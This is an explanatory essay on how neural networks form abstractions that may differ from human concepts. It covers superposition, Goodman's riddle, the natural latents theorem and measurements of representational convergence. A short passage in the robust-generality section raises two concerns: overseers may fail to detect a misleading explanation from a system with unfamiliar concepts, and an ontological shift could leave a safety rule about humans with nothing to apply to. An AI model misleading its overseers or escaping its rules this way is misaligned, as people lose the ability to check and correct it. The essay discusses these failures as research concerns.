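# Machine-learned abstractions that differ from human concepts, and why the difference may matter for robust generality

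## What is an abstraction, and how can a machine's differ from a person's?

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about many cases and discards the rest. People use abstractions whenever they sort, predict or plan. So do artificial neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots, image classifiers and protein-structure predictors. Engineers specify how a network learns but don't choose the abstractions it forms, which can be surprising. Some resemble ideas that people already have, while others match no human idea or do a familiar task in a way no person does. Much of the literature calls this second group "alien" abstractions, or more plainly, they are non-human abstractions. They matter for predicting how a system will behave in conditions that its developers never tried.

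In mathematical terms, an abstraction is a function from a large set of cases to a smaller set of labels, with many cases sharing each label. Shirt sizes are an example. The label M covers millions of bodies. It keeps roughly what a shop needs to know about chest and shoulders and leaves out everything else, including age, posture and shoe size. The compression is lossy, meaning that nobody can reconstruct a body from its label. The label is also specific to a purpose, since M doesn't help anyone buy shoes. Another manufacturer can set the boundary between M and L two centimetres higher without making a mistake.

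Smith and Medin (1981) describe a concept as one summary of a whole class, which greatly reduces what a mind has to store because it replaces separate descriptions of robins, chickens and a pet canary. Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, uses information theory to describe abstraction as preserving the distinctions that matter for behaviour and dropping the others. Shani also distinguishes abstraction, such as extracting the stripes common to many zebras while ignoring where each one lived, from generalisation, such as applying the result to an unfamiliar subspecies. Generalisation can fail even when the summary fitted every zebra so far.

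A concept is an abstraction that a mind or network reuses to sort, predict or act, and it need not have a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows for concepts that have no natural human description. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes that a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this test, the set of human concepts changes over time. It did not include *smartphone* a century ago, and the hunters of 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody now understands.

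### How a network holds a concept

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, passes the sum through a fixed function and outputs the result. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the network's output. An input, such as a photograph or a sentence, produces a pattern of activity across the neurons of each layer, which is the network's representation of that input. An embedding is this representation written as a list of numbers. A list of *d* numbers marks a point in a space of *d* dimensions, so one can measure the distance between the embeddings of two inputs.

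In such a space a concept can take the form of a direction. The classic illustration uses embeddings of words:

emb(king) − emb(queen) ≈ emb(man) − emb(woman)

Among word vectors, the step from *queen* to *king* is roughly the same as the step from *woman* to *man*, so one direction represents gender in both pairs. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to neural networks in general. It holds that a layer's activity is approximately a sum, *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where each *W* is a fixed direction representing one feature of the input and each *x* measures how strongly that feature is present. If so, researchers can detect a feature by measuring activity along its direction and strengthen it by adding more of that direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this arrangement: a neuron in the next layer already computes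 a weighted sum, so it can pick out a direction in one step.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some features are. There are counterexamples to the strong version. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week on a circle. They don't rule out the weak version, but it is hard to falsify, and support for it from one feature of one model doesn't justify conclusions about others. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, which seems about right.

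In language models, a concept seems rarely to have a neuron to itself. The same neuron might fire for the name of a city, the way a date is written and a piece of program code (an example adapted from *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues explain them by superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions can have only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with *d*.

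Two neurons can represent five features. Two perpendicular directions would represent two features without interference but leave out the other three. Five directions spread like the points of a regular pentagon can represent all five, but with some interference. When one feature is fully on, its two neighbours also appear to be on at a strength of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the other two read about −0.81. The network can set negative readings to zero and subtract a small threshold to remove the remaining false readings. This works while features are sparse, meaning that few are on at once. When several coincide, their false readings add up and the pattern becomes ambiguous.

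Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, since neurons can become polysemantic even in a network with enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Whatever the cause, a concept inside a network has no label and may have no single location. (Sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's activity as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, are one attempt to separate the mixed features.) Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for saying that some part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must change what the network does with the concept. The second condition is needed because a part that becomes active when wolves appear might contribute nothing to the answer "wolf".

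### What a human concept is

Psychologists and philosophers have not settled on one account of human concepts. They have proposed several, three of which bear on machines.

In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch begins with the principle that categories should give the most information for the least effort. They can do this because some attributes tend to occur together in the perceived world, as wings do with feathers more often than with fur. Most categories have no sharp boundaries, and people understand them through their clearest cases, or prototypes. People call a robin a bird without qualification, but they might say that a penguin is "technically" a bird. The best examples share the most attributes with other members of the category and the fewest with members of competing categories. This account is easy to apply to embeddings, where a category can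 be a cluster of points and a typical member a point near the middle. But Rosch warns that facts about typicality are not enough to establish how a mind stores or processes a category.

Grouping things by resemblance requires deciding which attributes count and how much. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that people decide this using intuitive theories, which are webs of concepts that explain and predict events in some domain. An okapi has zebra-like stripes, but a person who learns about its ancestry stops counting it as a kind of zebra, because ancestry explains more about an animal than its markings do. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2011) argues that children start with some innate concepts, including ones that are not merely sensory, and that their concepts then change qualitatively in episodes. A concept gets part of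 its meaning from the inferences it permits, so concepts from before and after such a change, such as a young child's and an adult's, may not translate into each other.

The third account is based on shared language. Rosch studied the categories that a culture's language encodes, and she accepted that people may pick out "wings" as a separate part of an animal partly because they already have the word "bird". Some concepts exist only by agreement. A chess pawn, an example in the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, is whatever piece the players agree to move by the pawn's rules, and studying the wood would not reveal that it is a pawn. People also need to be understood, which favours concepts that others can learn.

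These accounts of concepts can be compatible. In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) defend a pluralist view, on which one concept can be linked to several kinds of structure. This makes it harder to judge whether a machine "has" a human concept. A network could rate robins as better examples of birds than penguins, as people do, and still lack whatever lets a person recognize that an okapi is not a zebra.

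### Three ways to differ

A machine's concept can depart from a person's in its boundary, in its computation, or in having no human counterpart at all.

Freiesleben's example of a displaced boundary is an image classifier that learns to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If most of the wolf pictures have snow in them, the machine's category and the human one agree on nearly every photograph, but they disagree on a husky on a ski slope. The classifier is using one human concept, snow, in place of another, wolf.

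Two systems can also agree on every case but compute the answer differently, so we can't tell from the answers alone which method each one used. Someone adding 27 and 35 by the school method adds the units, carries the one and adds the tens to get 62. Lee and colleagues list several language models that represent the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral, an arrangement with no counterpart in column addition.

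A machine can also learn concepts that people lack. In a hypothetical example from Elhage and colleagues, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein shapes, discovers a chemical structure that matters for folding but that people do not at first understand. Freiesleben's more ordinary example is a fine texture typical of sweaters. It reliably predicts "sweater", but people do not use it, probably because other features are easier to see from a distance. Rosch pointed out long before that dogs must perceive a structure of smells that no human can detect. Similarly, a network that receives exact pixel values has access to regularities that human eyes blur.

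Each of the three differences requires different evidence. Testing a system's answers can reveal that it draws a concept's boundary in a different place than people do, provided the test includes cases that the system and people would classify differently. Detecting an unfamiliar method that always gets the right answer requires examining the system's internal workings. A concept that people lack will be missed by a search for familiar concepts.

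### Why past data cannot choose the concept

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to doubt that enough data would force a machine to learn the human concept. Suppose that a jeweller has examined 1,000 emeralds and found every one green. Each stone is an instance of "all emeralds are green", and the generalisation seems well supported. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines an object as *grue* if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. All 1,000 stones are therefore grue as well as green. "All emeralds are grue" has the same instances supporting it, yet it implies that the next emerald out of the ground will be blue. This doesn't require any stone to change colour, because the word merely groups observed green things with unobserved blue ones.

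Goodman argued that grue seems contrived, with a date hidden in its definition, only to people who start from green and blue. He added *bleen*, for things that are blue and observed or green and unobserved. Someone raised on grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if observed before now, bleen if not", and would find green the contrived word. Goodman concluded that logical form cannot separate good predicates from bad, and that people favour green because they have long used it successfully in predictions. Frank Jackson objected in 1975 that the jeweller's stones are grue only because somebody looked at them. Had they stayed buried, they would have been green and unobserved, hence not grue, so they are a poor guide to stones still in the ground. The objection is a good one, but it relies on knowing what the stones would have been like if nobody had looked at them, which a list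 of observations does not contain. Goodman's appeal to past usage also relies on information outside the list.

A similar problem arises in statistics because, as Freiesleben notes, being the best possible predictor fixes a function's values only for inputs that have some chance of occurring. Two functions that agree on all of those inputs but differ elsewhere have the same expected error, so training provides no basis for choosing between them. For example, "wolf" and "animal on snow" are such a pair if the training pictures never show one without the other.

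Something besides the data has to determine which abstractions a learner forms. In a network, the architecture, starting weights and training procedure do this, and engineers call these influences inductive biases. In people, the candidates include the senses, bodily needs and an inherited language. Human categories are not arbitrary. Rosch opens with a taxonomy from Jorge Luis Borges that sorts animals into classes such as the embalmed and those that have just broken a flower vase, and observes that no culture classifies anything this way. Goodman's argument is therefore compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world's structure leads many kinds of mind to the same concepts. The argument leaves open whether people and machines share enough of the other influences to form the same concepts.

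### Robust generality, and two worries

Robust generality is competence across many tasks that survives changes from the training conditions. A pocket calculator is robust but narrow, whereas a chatbot may be able to discuss anything and still stumble when someone rewords a question. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution. High accuracy on new examples that resemble the training data is weak evidence that a system will handle out-of-distribution inputs. The wolf detector, for example, would do well on more pictures from the same collection despite relying on snow.

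Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) give a simple example in *How are linear representations learned?* A network sees squares and circles, each either red or blue. Subtracting its average embedding of red circles from that of red squares gives a vector for shape among red items, *u*(red), and the blue items give another, *u*(blue). The cosine of the angle between these vectors, α, equals 1 when they point the same way. Under mild assumptions, a simple shape classifier trained only on red items makes fewer errors on blue ones as α rises, and at α = 0 it performs at chance. The classifier therefore transfers between colours to the extent that the network represents shape separately from colour.

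The mathematics does not depend on whether the concept is human. A non-human abstraction that matched the world more closely than human ones do could work better in new conditions. A familiar concept such as snow can also fail badly when it is used as a proxy for the wrong thing. Non-human abstractions still raise two concerns.

One concern is that people cannot understand these abstractions. Barez and colleagues describe an interpretability gap between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities or better) argues that unfamiliar concepts would widen this gap, and compares the human overseer to someone in the year 500 listening to a modern physicist explain electronics. The overseer might not understand even an honest explanation, and would find it hard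 to detect a misleading one. The concern applies least to displaced boundaries, since anyone can understand a snow detector after finding it.

The other worry is that behaviour built on such abstractions can change abruptly. The same essay describes an ontological shift, in which a system starts or stops believing in an entire class of things. Suppose developers give a system a safety rule about human beings, and the system later reorganises its model of the world so that "human beings" is no longer one of its categories. The rule then has nothing to apply to. The essay's author is unsure how much of a problem this would be in practice. Capability could similarly jump, because a new abstraction sometimes makes many hard problems easy at once, as when a mathematician recognises a known structure in an unfamiliar question. Behaviour can also change abruptly when only the input changes and the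 system stays the same, as when the wolf detector is shown a wolf on grass.

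## Should different minds be expected to form the same concepts?

Non-human abstractions would be less worrying if they were rare. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that they should be, at least among capable systems. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set it out as three separate claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021).

*Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away takes far fewer numbers to write down than the system itself. Wentworth's example is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, while chaos magnifies the smallest uncertainty about positions and speeds until nobody can predict them. Only those three fixed numbers are therefore useful to an observer outside the box. AISafety.info, an introductory site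 on AI safety, gives the example of a wheel. Describing it atom by atom would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a handful describing its shape and how it rotates are enough to know how it affects other things.

*Human-compatibility* is the claim that these short summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, such as wheels and trees. *Convergence* is the claim that many kinds of minds, including artificial ones, learn approximately the same summaries. Any of the three claims could fail without the others. For instance, the world might be easy to summarize, while people divide it into concepts that other minds don't share.

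Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. One could simulate a realistic system in detail, calculate what information about it remains relevant far away, and check whether that information fits in a short summary and whether people recognise it. Convergence is a more mathematical question, though experiments would be needed to find out which theorems are worth proving.

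Some everyday evidence suggests that different minds form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the likely meanings. Neural networks contain a lot of structure that people can interpret, and engineers can merge separately trained networks with some success. The stronger Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks are converging on one shared representation. But babies have similar brains and networks have similar training data, so none of this shows that the world causes the agreement.

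### Quine's problem

There is also an argument that agreement should not be expected at all. It rests on a problem that Wentworth and Lorell take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, citing a 1975 paper. Two models of the world can make exactly the same predictions about everything anyone could observe and still have radically different internal structures, so no observation could decide between them. In Goodman's riddle, by contrast, "green" and "grue" fit every emerald so far but give different predictions for the next one, so digging it up would decide between them.

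Suppose one weather forecaster reasons about fronts and pressure systems, while another uses a table that gives a probability for every possible sequence of instrument readings. If their forecasts always agree, no future reading can show that one of them has the right concepts. Most networks are trained to predict, and success at prediction doesn't seem to settle how a network makes its predictions.

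Wentworth and Lorell respond with a weaker requirement than full agreement. They look for conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concept can be recovered from the other agent's concepts, whatever those are.

### The theorem

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which might be readings from two different places. Each model also contains a latent variable, an unobserved quantity used to explain the observations. Alice's latent is *A* and Bob's is *B*, and the two need not resemble each other.

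The theorem assumes that the agents agree on predictions, meaning that both models give every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂ the same probability. It also assumes *mediation*, which requires each latent to account for everything the two observations have in common. For Alice,

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = P(*X*₁ | *A*) × P(*X*₂ | *A*)

so that anyone who knows *A* learns nothing further about *X*₂ from seeing *X*₁. The bias of a loaded die is a mediator in this sense. Early rolls help to predict later ones, but only because they give away the bias, and someone who already knew the bias could ignore them.

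A further condition, *redundancy*, requires each observation to determine the latent by itself, so that *A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. In a photograph of a bicycle, the frame's colour is redundant across small patches of the frame, since any one of them reveals it.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed molecular states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Temperature is redundant because each chunk contains enough molecules to give a precise estimate of it, and the two estimates agree. It also mediates because chaos has scrambled everything else, so once the temperature is known, *X*₁ doesn't help predict *X*₂. The latent "warmer than 300 kelvin" is redundant but doesn't mediate, because a more exact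 reading from one chunk would still improve predictions about the other. The complete state of the first chunk mediates but isn't redundant, because it can't be worked out from the second.

The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant quantity. Consider a quantity *R* with only a few possible values, such as "hot" and "cold". Suppose Bob's latent *B* is a mediator, and let *p* be the probability that *R* is "hot" given a particular value of *B*. Each observation alone determines *R*, and the two are independent given *B*, so the probability that both indicate "hot" is *p* × *p*. But they always indicate the same value of *R*, so this probability must also equal *p*. The equation *p* = *p*² holds only when *p* is 0 or 1, so *B* determines *R*.

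If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so Bob's latent determines hers. This guarantee doesn't require Alice to know anything else about how Bob thinks.

The converse also holds, and the proof relies on Bob's freedom to choose odd concepts. He could use the whole of *X*₁ as his latent, which mediates trivially because someone who knows *X*₁ learns nothing more by looking at *X*₁ again. He could equally use *X*₂. If Alice wants a latent that can be recovered from any latent Bob might use, it must be recoverable from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So only natural latents come with the guarantee.

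The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent contains the natural one, but not the reverse. If his latent is the complete state of the first chunk of gas, it contains the temperature along with the positions of all the molecules, and Bob may have no separate concept of temperature. The two latents carry the same information only if his is natural too. The theorem therefore supports translation between minds but doesn't show that they converge on the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell argue for convergence informally. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a mind with limited capacity has a reason to keep it and drop the rest. It is also the largest redundant quantity, which should make it attractive to a mind that can't rely on any single input. This argument seems plausible, but it doesn't prove that trained networks learn natural latents.

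The theorem tolerates small errors in its conditions, which matters because real cases satisfy them only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two majorities nearly always match. Averaged over all possible biases, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

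### A case that works and a case that fails

Wentworth and Lorell also give a test for whether an exact natural latent exists. Some quantity must be computable with certainty from either observation, and the observations must be independent once its value is known.

Suppose two newspapers report the same yes-or-no referendum result and fill the rest of their pages with unrelated advertisements. Each paper then consists of one shared bit, *S*, plus independent noise. A reader can learn *S* from either paper, and a reader who knows *S* learns nothing about one paper's advertisements from the other's. These two properties make *S* a natural latent. A learner might organise its model around the entire contents of the first newspaper, but that model would still contain the referendum result.

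Now suppose the observations are the heights of two sisters, which are jointly Gaussian (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them) with a correlation of 0.5. Learning one height reduces the variance of the other by a quarter, and the information they share is −½ log₂(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.21 bits. But any height for one sister is compatible with any height for the other, so the only quantities that either height alone determines with certainty are constants. A constant can't explain the correlation, so no exact natural latent exists.

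Quine's problem then applies in full. Alice might posit a hidden family factor, *Z*, that contributes half of the variance in each height. *Z* mediates between the heights, but a single height leaves half of the variance in *Z* unexplained. Bob might use the first sister's height as his latent, which also mediates. Alice and Bob make identical predictions, but Alice can't recover *Z* from Bob's latent.

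More data can solve this problem. If each observation were a batch of 99 heights that all depended on the same *Z*, either batch alone would leave only a hundredth of the variance in *Z* unexplained, and a suitably coarse version of *Z* would be approximately natural. Temperature works so well because even a small volume of gas is an enormous batch of molecules.

### How safe are the assumptions?

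People and machines do not agree on all predictions, but the theorem requires agreement only about the two observations in question. The more difficult problem is that agreement in practice is never exact. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a broad family of networks that includes language models and image classifiers. These networks assign a vector to each input and another to each possible answer, and give an answer more probability the better the two vectors line up. If two such networks give identical probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then a linear map (a combination of stretching, rotating and shearing) turns one network's vectors into the other's.

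Near-agreement between two networks' predictions guarantees much less about their representations. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of networks that group inputs into the same clusters but arrange those clusters differently. For example, one network might put cats beside dogs while the other puts cats beside lorries. They then lengthen the answer vectors, which makes both networks more confident in the same answers. The difference between the networks' predictions shrinks towards zero, but their embeddings don't change, and no linear map relates them. The same thing seems to happen in practice. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, performed similarly well with substantially different representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, which gives some support to the view that representations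 converge.

This doesn't contradict Wentworth and Lorell's result, because rearranged clusters can still determine each other, even if the translation isn't linear. But "determines" can be a weak relation. A scrambled file determines the original in the same sense, even if unscrambling it would take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone could find it or run it in practice.

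Agreement about how to divide the observations matters just as much. Suppose we describe the two sisters by the sum of their heights and the difference between them, which together contain exactly the same information as the two heights. If both heights have the same variance, the sum and the difference are independent, so there is nothing for a latent to explain. A constant then passes both tests and is a trivial natural latent, even though the original pair of heights had no exact one.

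Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observations as separate in space or time. This is a sensible default for physical objects, because two minds in the same space would probably both treat distant places as different. The right default is less obvious for a language model's text, or for subjects such as law and mathematics, where nothing has a location.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that many distributions have no natural latent, and that the interesting ones are usually approximate. A looser definition covers more cases. In an example from the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"), a bathroom's temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether a person gets goose pimples. Temperature explains the connection between mirror and skin, and someone who has seen one learns almost nothing more about the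 temperature from the other. But neither observation determines the temperature. Temperature is then a *stochastic* natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a latent that each observation nearly determines, here something like "cold enough to fog the mirror". Their 2025 proof contained a step that they could not repair. A new, computer-checked proof followed in August 2026.

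*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that human groups on different continents form concepts for the same stable regularities, but that inquiry keeps moving the boundaries of high-level concepts and sometimes splits or merges them. The theorem explains part of this pattern. If an old theory was right about two parts of the world, its natural latents for those parts survive in any new theory that fully explains how the parts are connected, but the theorem does not guarantee the survival of concepts that rested on mistaken predictions.

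### Do concepts depend on sensors and goals?

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds form the same concepts, they do so almost entirely because they are alike. For example, a system with a colour camera could form a concept of blue, but an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera could not. Honeybees recognise the dance that signals flowers about 40 metres away. People can learn what the dance means, but this took years of study by people who wanted to understand bees, so it is not a good example of natural convergence.

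The essay's clearest example is a game on a board of 36 squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and flips the colours. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, this player could store a separate instruction for every square and would need no abstraction, but with limited memory it would do well to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A second player, with the same view of the board and the same memory but a different goal, scores points for a white rim and a black middle, and would form the concepts "rim" and "middle" instead. According to the essay, if the hypothesis holds only for minds with similar sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals, it is close to the claim that identical minds think alike.

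A reply beneath the essay concedes only that the minds must share most of their environment. Different sensors make convergence harder but don't prevent it. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they came to use concepts of both as their abilities grew. The reply also accepts that a failure to converge across different goals would count against the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward general-purpose ability and the systems actually have it. Narrower systems would each use a subset of the same natural abstractions. The reply argues that a mind could reason correctly by tracking every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation, while a bad summary would take little computation but give wrong answers. Reasoning correctly with little computation requires using the natural abstractions.

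Another commenter suggests putting both players on the same board. Each then has to predict the other, so the first player has a reason to learn "rim" and "middle". This is a good answer for minds that have to deal with one another, but it makes the other player's goals part of the environment.

The board game is a less damaging counterexample than it looks, because its squares start out in random colours. No square carries information about any other, so the theorem would predict at most a trivial shared concept there. The physical world has far more redundancy. Still, the game shows that a concept can be useful without being natural, and many human concepts, such as the chess pawn, come from people's purposes or agreements.

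The reply about general ability keeps the hypothesis from being trivial, but it also lets a defender explain away almost any failure to converge by saying that the system wasn't capable enough yet. The claim about a common stock of concepts is easier to test, since it implies that limited systems should share some concepts outright and lack others, with few blends in between. The essay also describes a suggestion by the researcher Alex Altair that small changes in a system's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, and that large changes in abstractions might require exponentially different goals. That would make "natural" measurable, but the essay reports no known attempt to do this.

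### What this leaves open about human values

Much of the interest in the hypothesis comes from the hope that machines could learn what people care about. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that people care about trees and other people, not directly about the quantum state of the world. If those things are natural abstractions, a capable machine should have concepts of them, and the safety rule about human beings would still refer to something.

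Values are a harder case. AISafety.info considers it unlikely that any specific moral outlook, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is a natural abstraction, although some parts of human values might be, along with many of the things that values are about. Even a natural latent for "what these people value" would only help a machine predict those people, because the theorem is about prediction and not about what a system tries to achieve. The theorem also doesn't help anyone locate the concept inside a particular network, a problem known as ontology identification.

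The approximate version of the theorem also limits uncertainty only on average. Suppose that two concepts of "person" match except in one kind of case that comes up once in a million observations, where knowing whether the first concept applies leaves yes and no equally likely for the second. This mismatch adds only a millionth of a bit to the average uncertainty. Translation between the concepts would be nearly perfect on average but no better than a coin toss in those cases, which might be common in a new environment.

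## Are neural networks converging on one shared representation?

The theorem about natural latents shows when a translation between two minds must exist, but not what trained networks have in common. Researchers can measure that by giving several networks the same inputs and comparing their embeddings. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and capable networks are supposed to recover the same model of the things that cast them.

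Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for every task. A larger network is also more likely to reach the best solution, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which makes large networks less likely to use their spare capacity in idiosyncratic ways.

They can prove convergence in an idealised world. Suppose that each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share either. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. After ideal training, the dot product of two embeddings, which measures how well they line up, is

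*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))] + constant

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur near each other. If umbrellas turn up near puddles eight times as often as chance would predict, the first term is log 8 for a network that sees pictures and also for one that reads sentences. Both networks therefore end up with the same table of similarities.

Real captions and photographs don't match one to one, since a sentence can fit many photographs and a photograph can fit many sentences. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the one-to-one assumption makes the tables identical. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof strictly holds only under this assumption, and suggest that otherwise the information two kinds of input share may limit how closely their representations can agree.

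### Scoring the agreement

Their main evidence is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Take *n* items that both networks can process, such as photographs with captions. For each item *i*, list the *k* other items with the nearest embeddings in network A, and do the same in network B. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that appear on both lists:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

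A score of 1 means every list matches. The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, and it works even if the two networks' embeddings have different numbers of dimensions.

Suppose an image model arranges five photographs along a line, with a wolf at 0, a husky at 1, a sledge at 3, a cat at 7 and a lorry at 12. The snowy pictures are close together. A language model arranges the captions in the same way, except that the cat and the sledge swap places, which puts the animals together. The nearest two neighbours of each item, closest first, are:

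| Item | Image model | Language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | husky, sledge | husky, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Husky | wolf, sledge | wolf, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Sledge | husky, wolf | cat, lorry | 0 of 2 |
| Cat | sledge, lorry | husky, wolf | 0 of 2 |
| Lorry | cat, sledge | sledge, cat | 2 of 2 |

With *k* = 2, the score is (½ + ½ + 0 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.4. With *k* = 1, only the wolf and the husky keep the same neighbour, and the score is again 0.4. But unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.5 for *k* = 2 and 0.25 for *k* = 1. A score of 0.4 is therefore below chance for *k* = 2 and above chance for *k* = 1, so a raw score means little without *k* and *n*, which determine the chance level.

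Huh and colleagues compared models on 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia, using each item's ten nearest neighbours. The chance score on this measure is just under 0.01. The better a language model was at predicting text, the higher it scored with image models that had never processed text. Among 78 image models, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. Yet the highest score between language and vision in the main comparison was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap reflected noise or major differences. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports further evidence of convergence from networks that learn to predict an environment, along with limits that depend on their architecture.

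### Large networks score higher by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that making networks wider or deeper can raise similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common.

Width matters most for measures of global similarity, which compare whole tables of similarities between items. The best known, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is roughly a correlation between two networks' tables. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 1,024 random embeddings are nearly all at right angles to one another. Each item is then about equally unlike every other item in both networks, so the tables match even when the embeddings have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues prove, for a simple random model, that CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of items stays fixed, whatever the true similarity. The neighbour score is largely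 unaffected because its chance level depends only on *k* and *n*.

Depth can affect the reported similarity of two networks. Nobody knows in advance which of their layers correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 20-layer networks give 400 chances of a high score, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues calibrate each score by shuffling. They match every photograph to its own caption and find the highest score across all pairs of layers. Then they reassign the captions at random, using the same reassignment for every layer, and find the highest score again. They repeat the shuffling several hundred times to see what scores arise without any real correspondence. The threshold *c* is the value that only about 5% of these shuffled scores exceed. If the original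 score *s* is above the threshold, the calibrated score is (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), and otherwise it is zero. For example, a score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.25, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. For a version of CKA with a built-in correction for small samples, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The neighbour score's correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so calibration mostly removed the growth of global similarity with ability, not the similarity itself.

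Gröger and colleagues also tested whether networks agree on how far away an item's neighbours are. At the shortest distances, agreement was indistinguishable from chance for most pairs of networks. They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since two networks with the same distances between items would also have the same neighbours for each item.

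### From a thousand pairs to 15 million

An item's nearest neighbours among 1,024 photographs may not resemble it much. If the collection contains only a few cars, two networks can both place them nearest to another car because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the two networks might have different nearest neighbours for the same car, both of them sensible. The image network's might be a car in the same pose, and the language network's might be a caption about the same model of car.

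Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the set the neighbours are drawn from. They compared DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA. As the set grew from 1,024 image–text pairs to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. The score expected by chance also falls as the set grows, but it was below 0.01 to begin with, so it can't explain the drop. The scores at 15 million are still thousands of times higher than chance, but Koepke and colleagues found that most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped by a few pixels.

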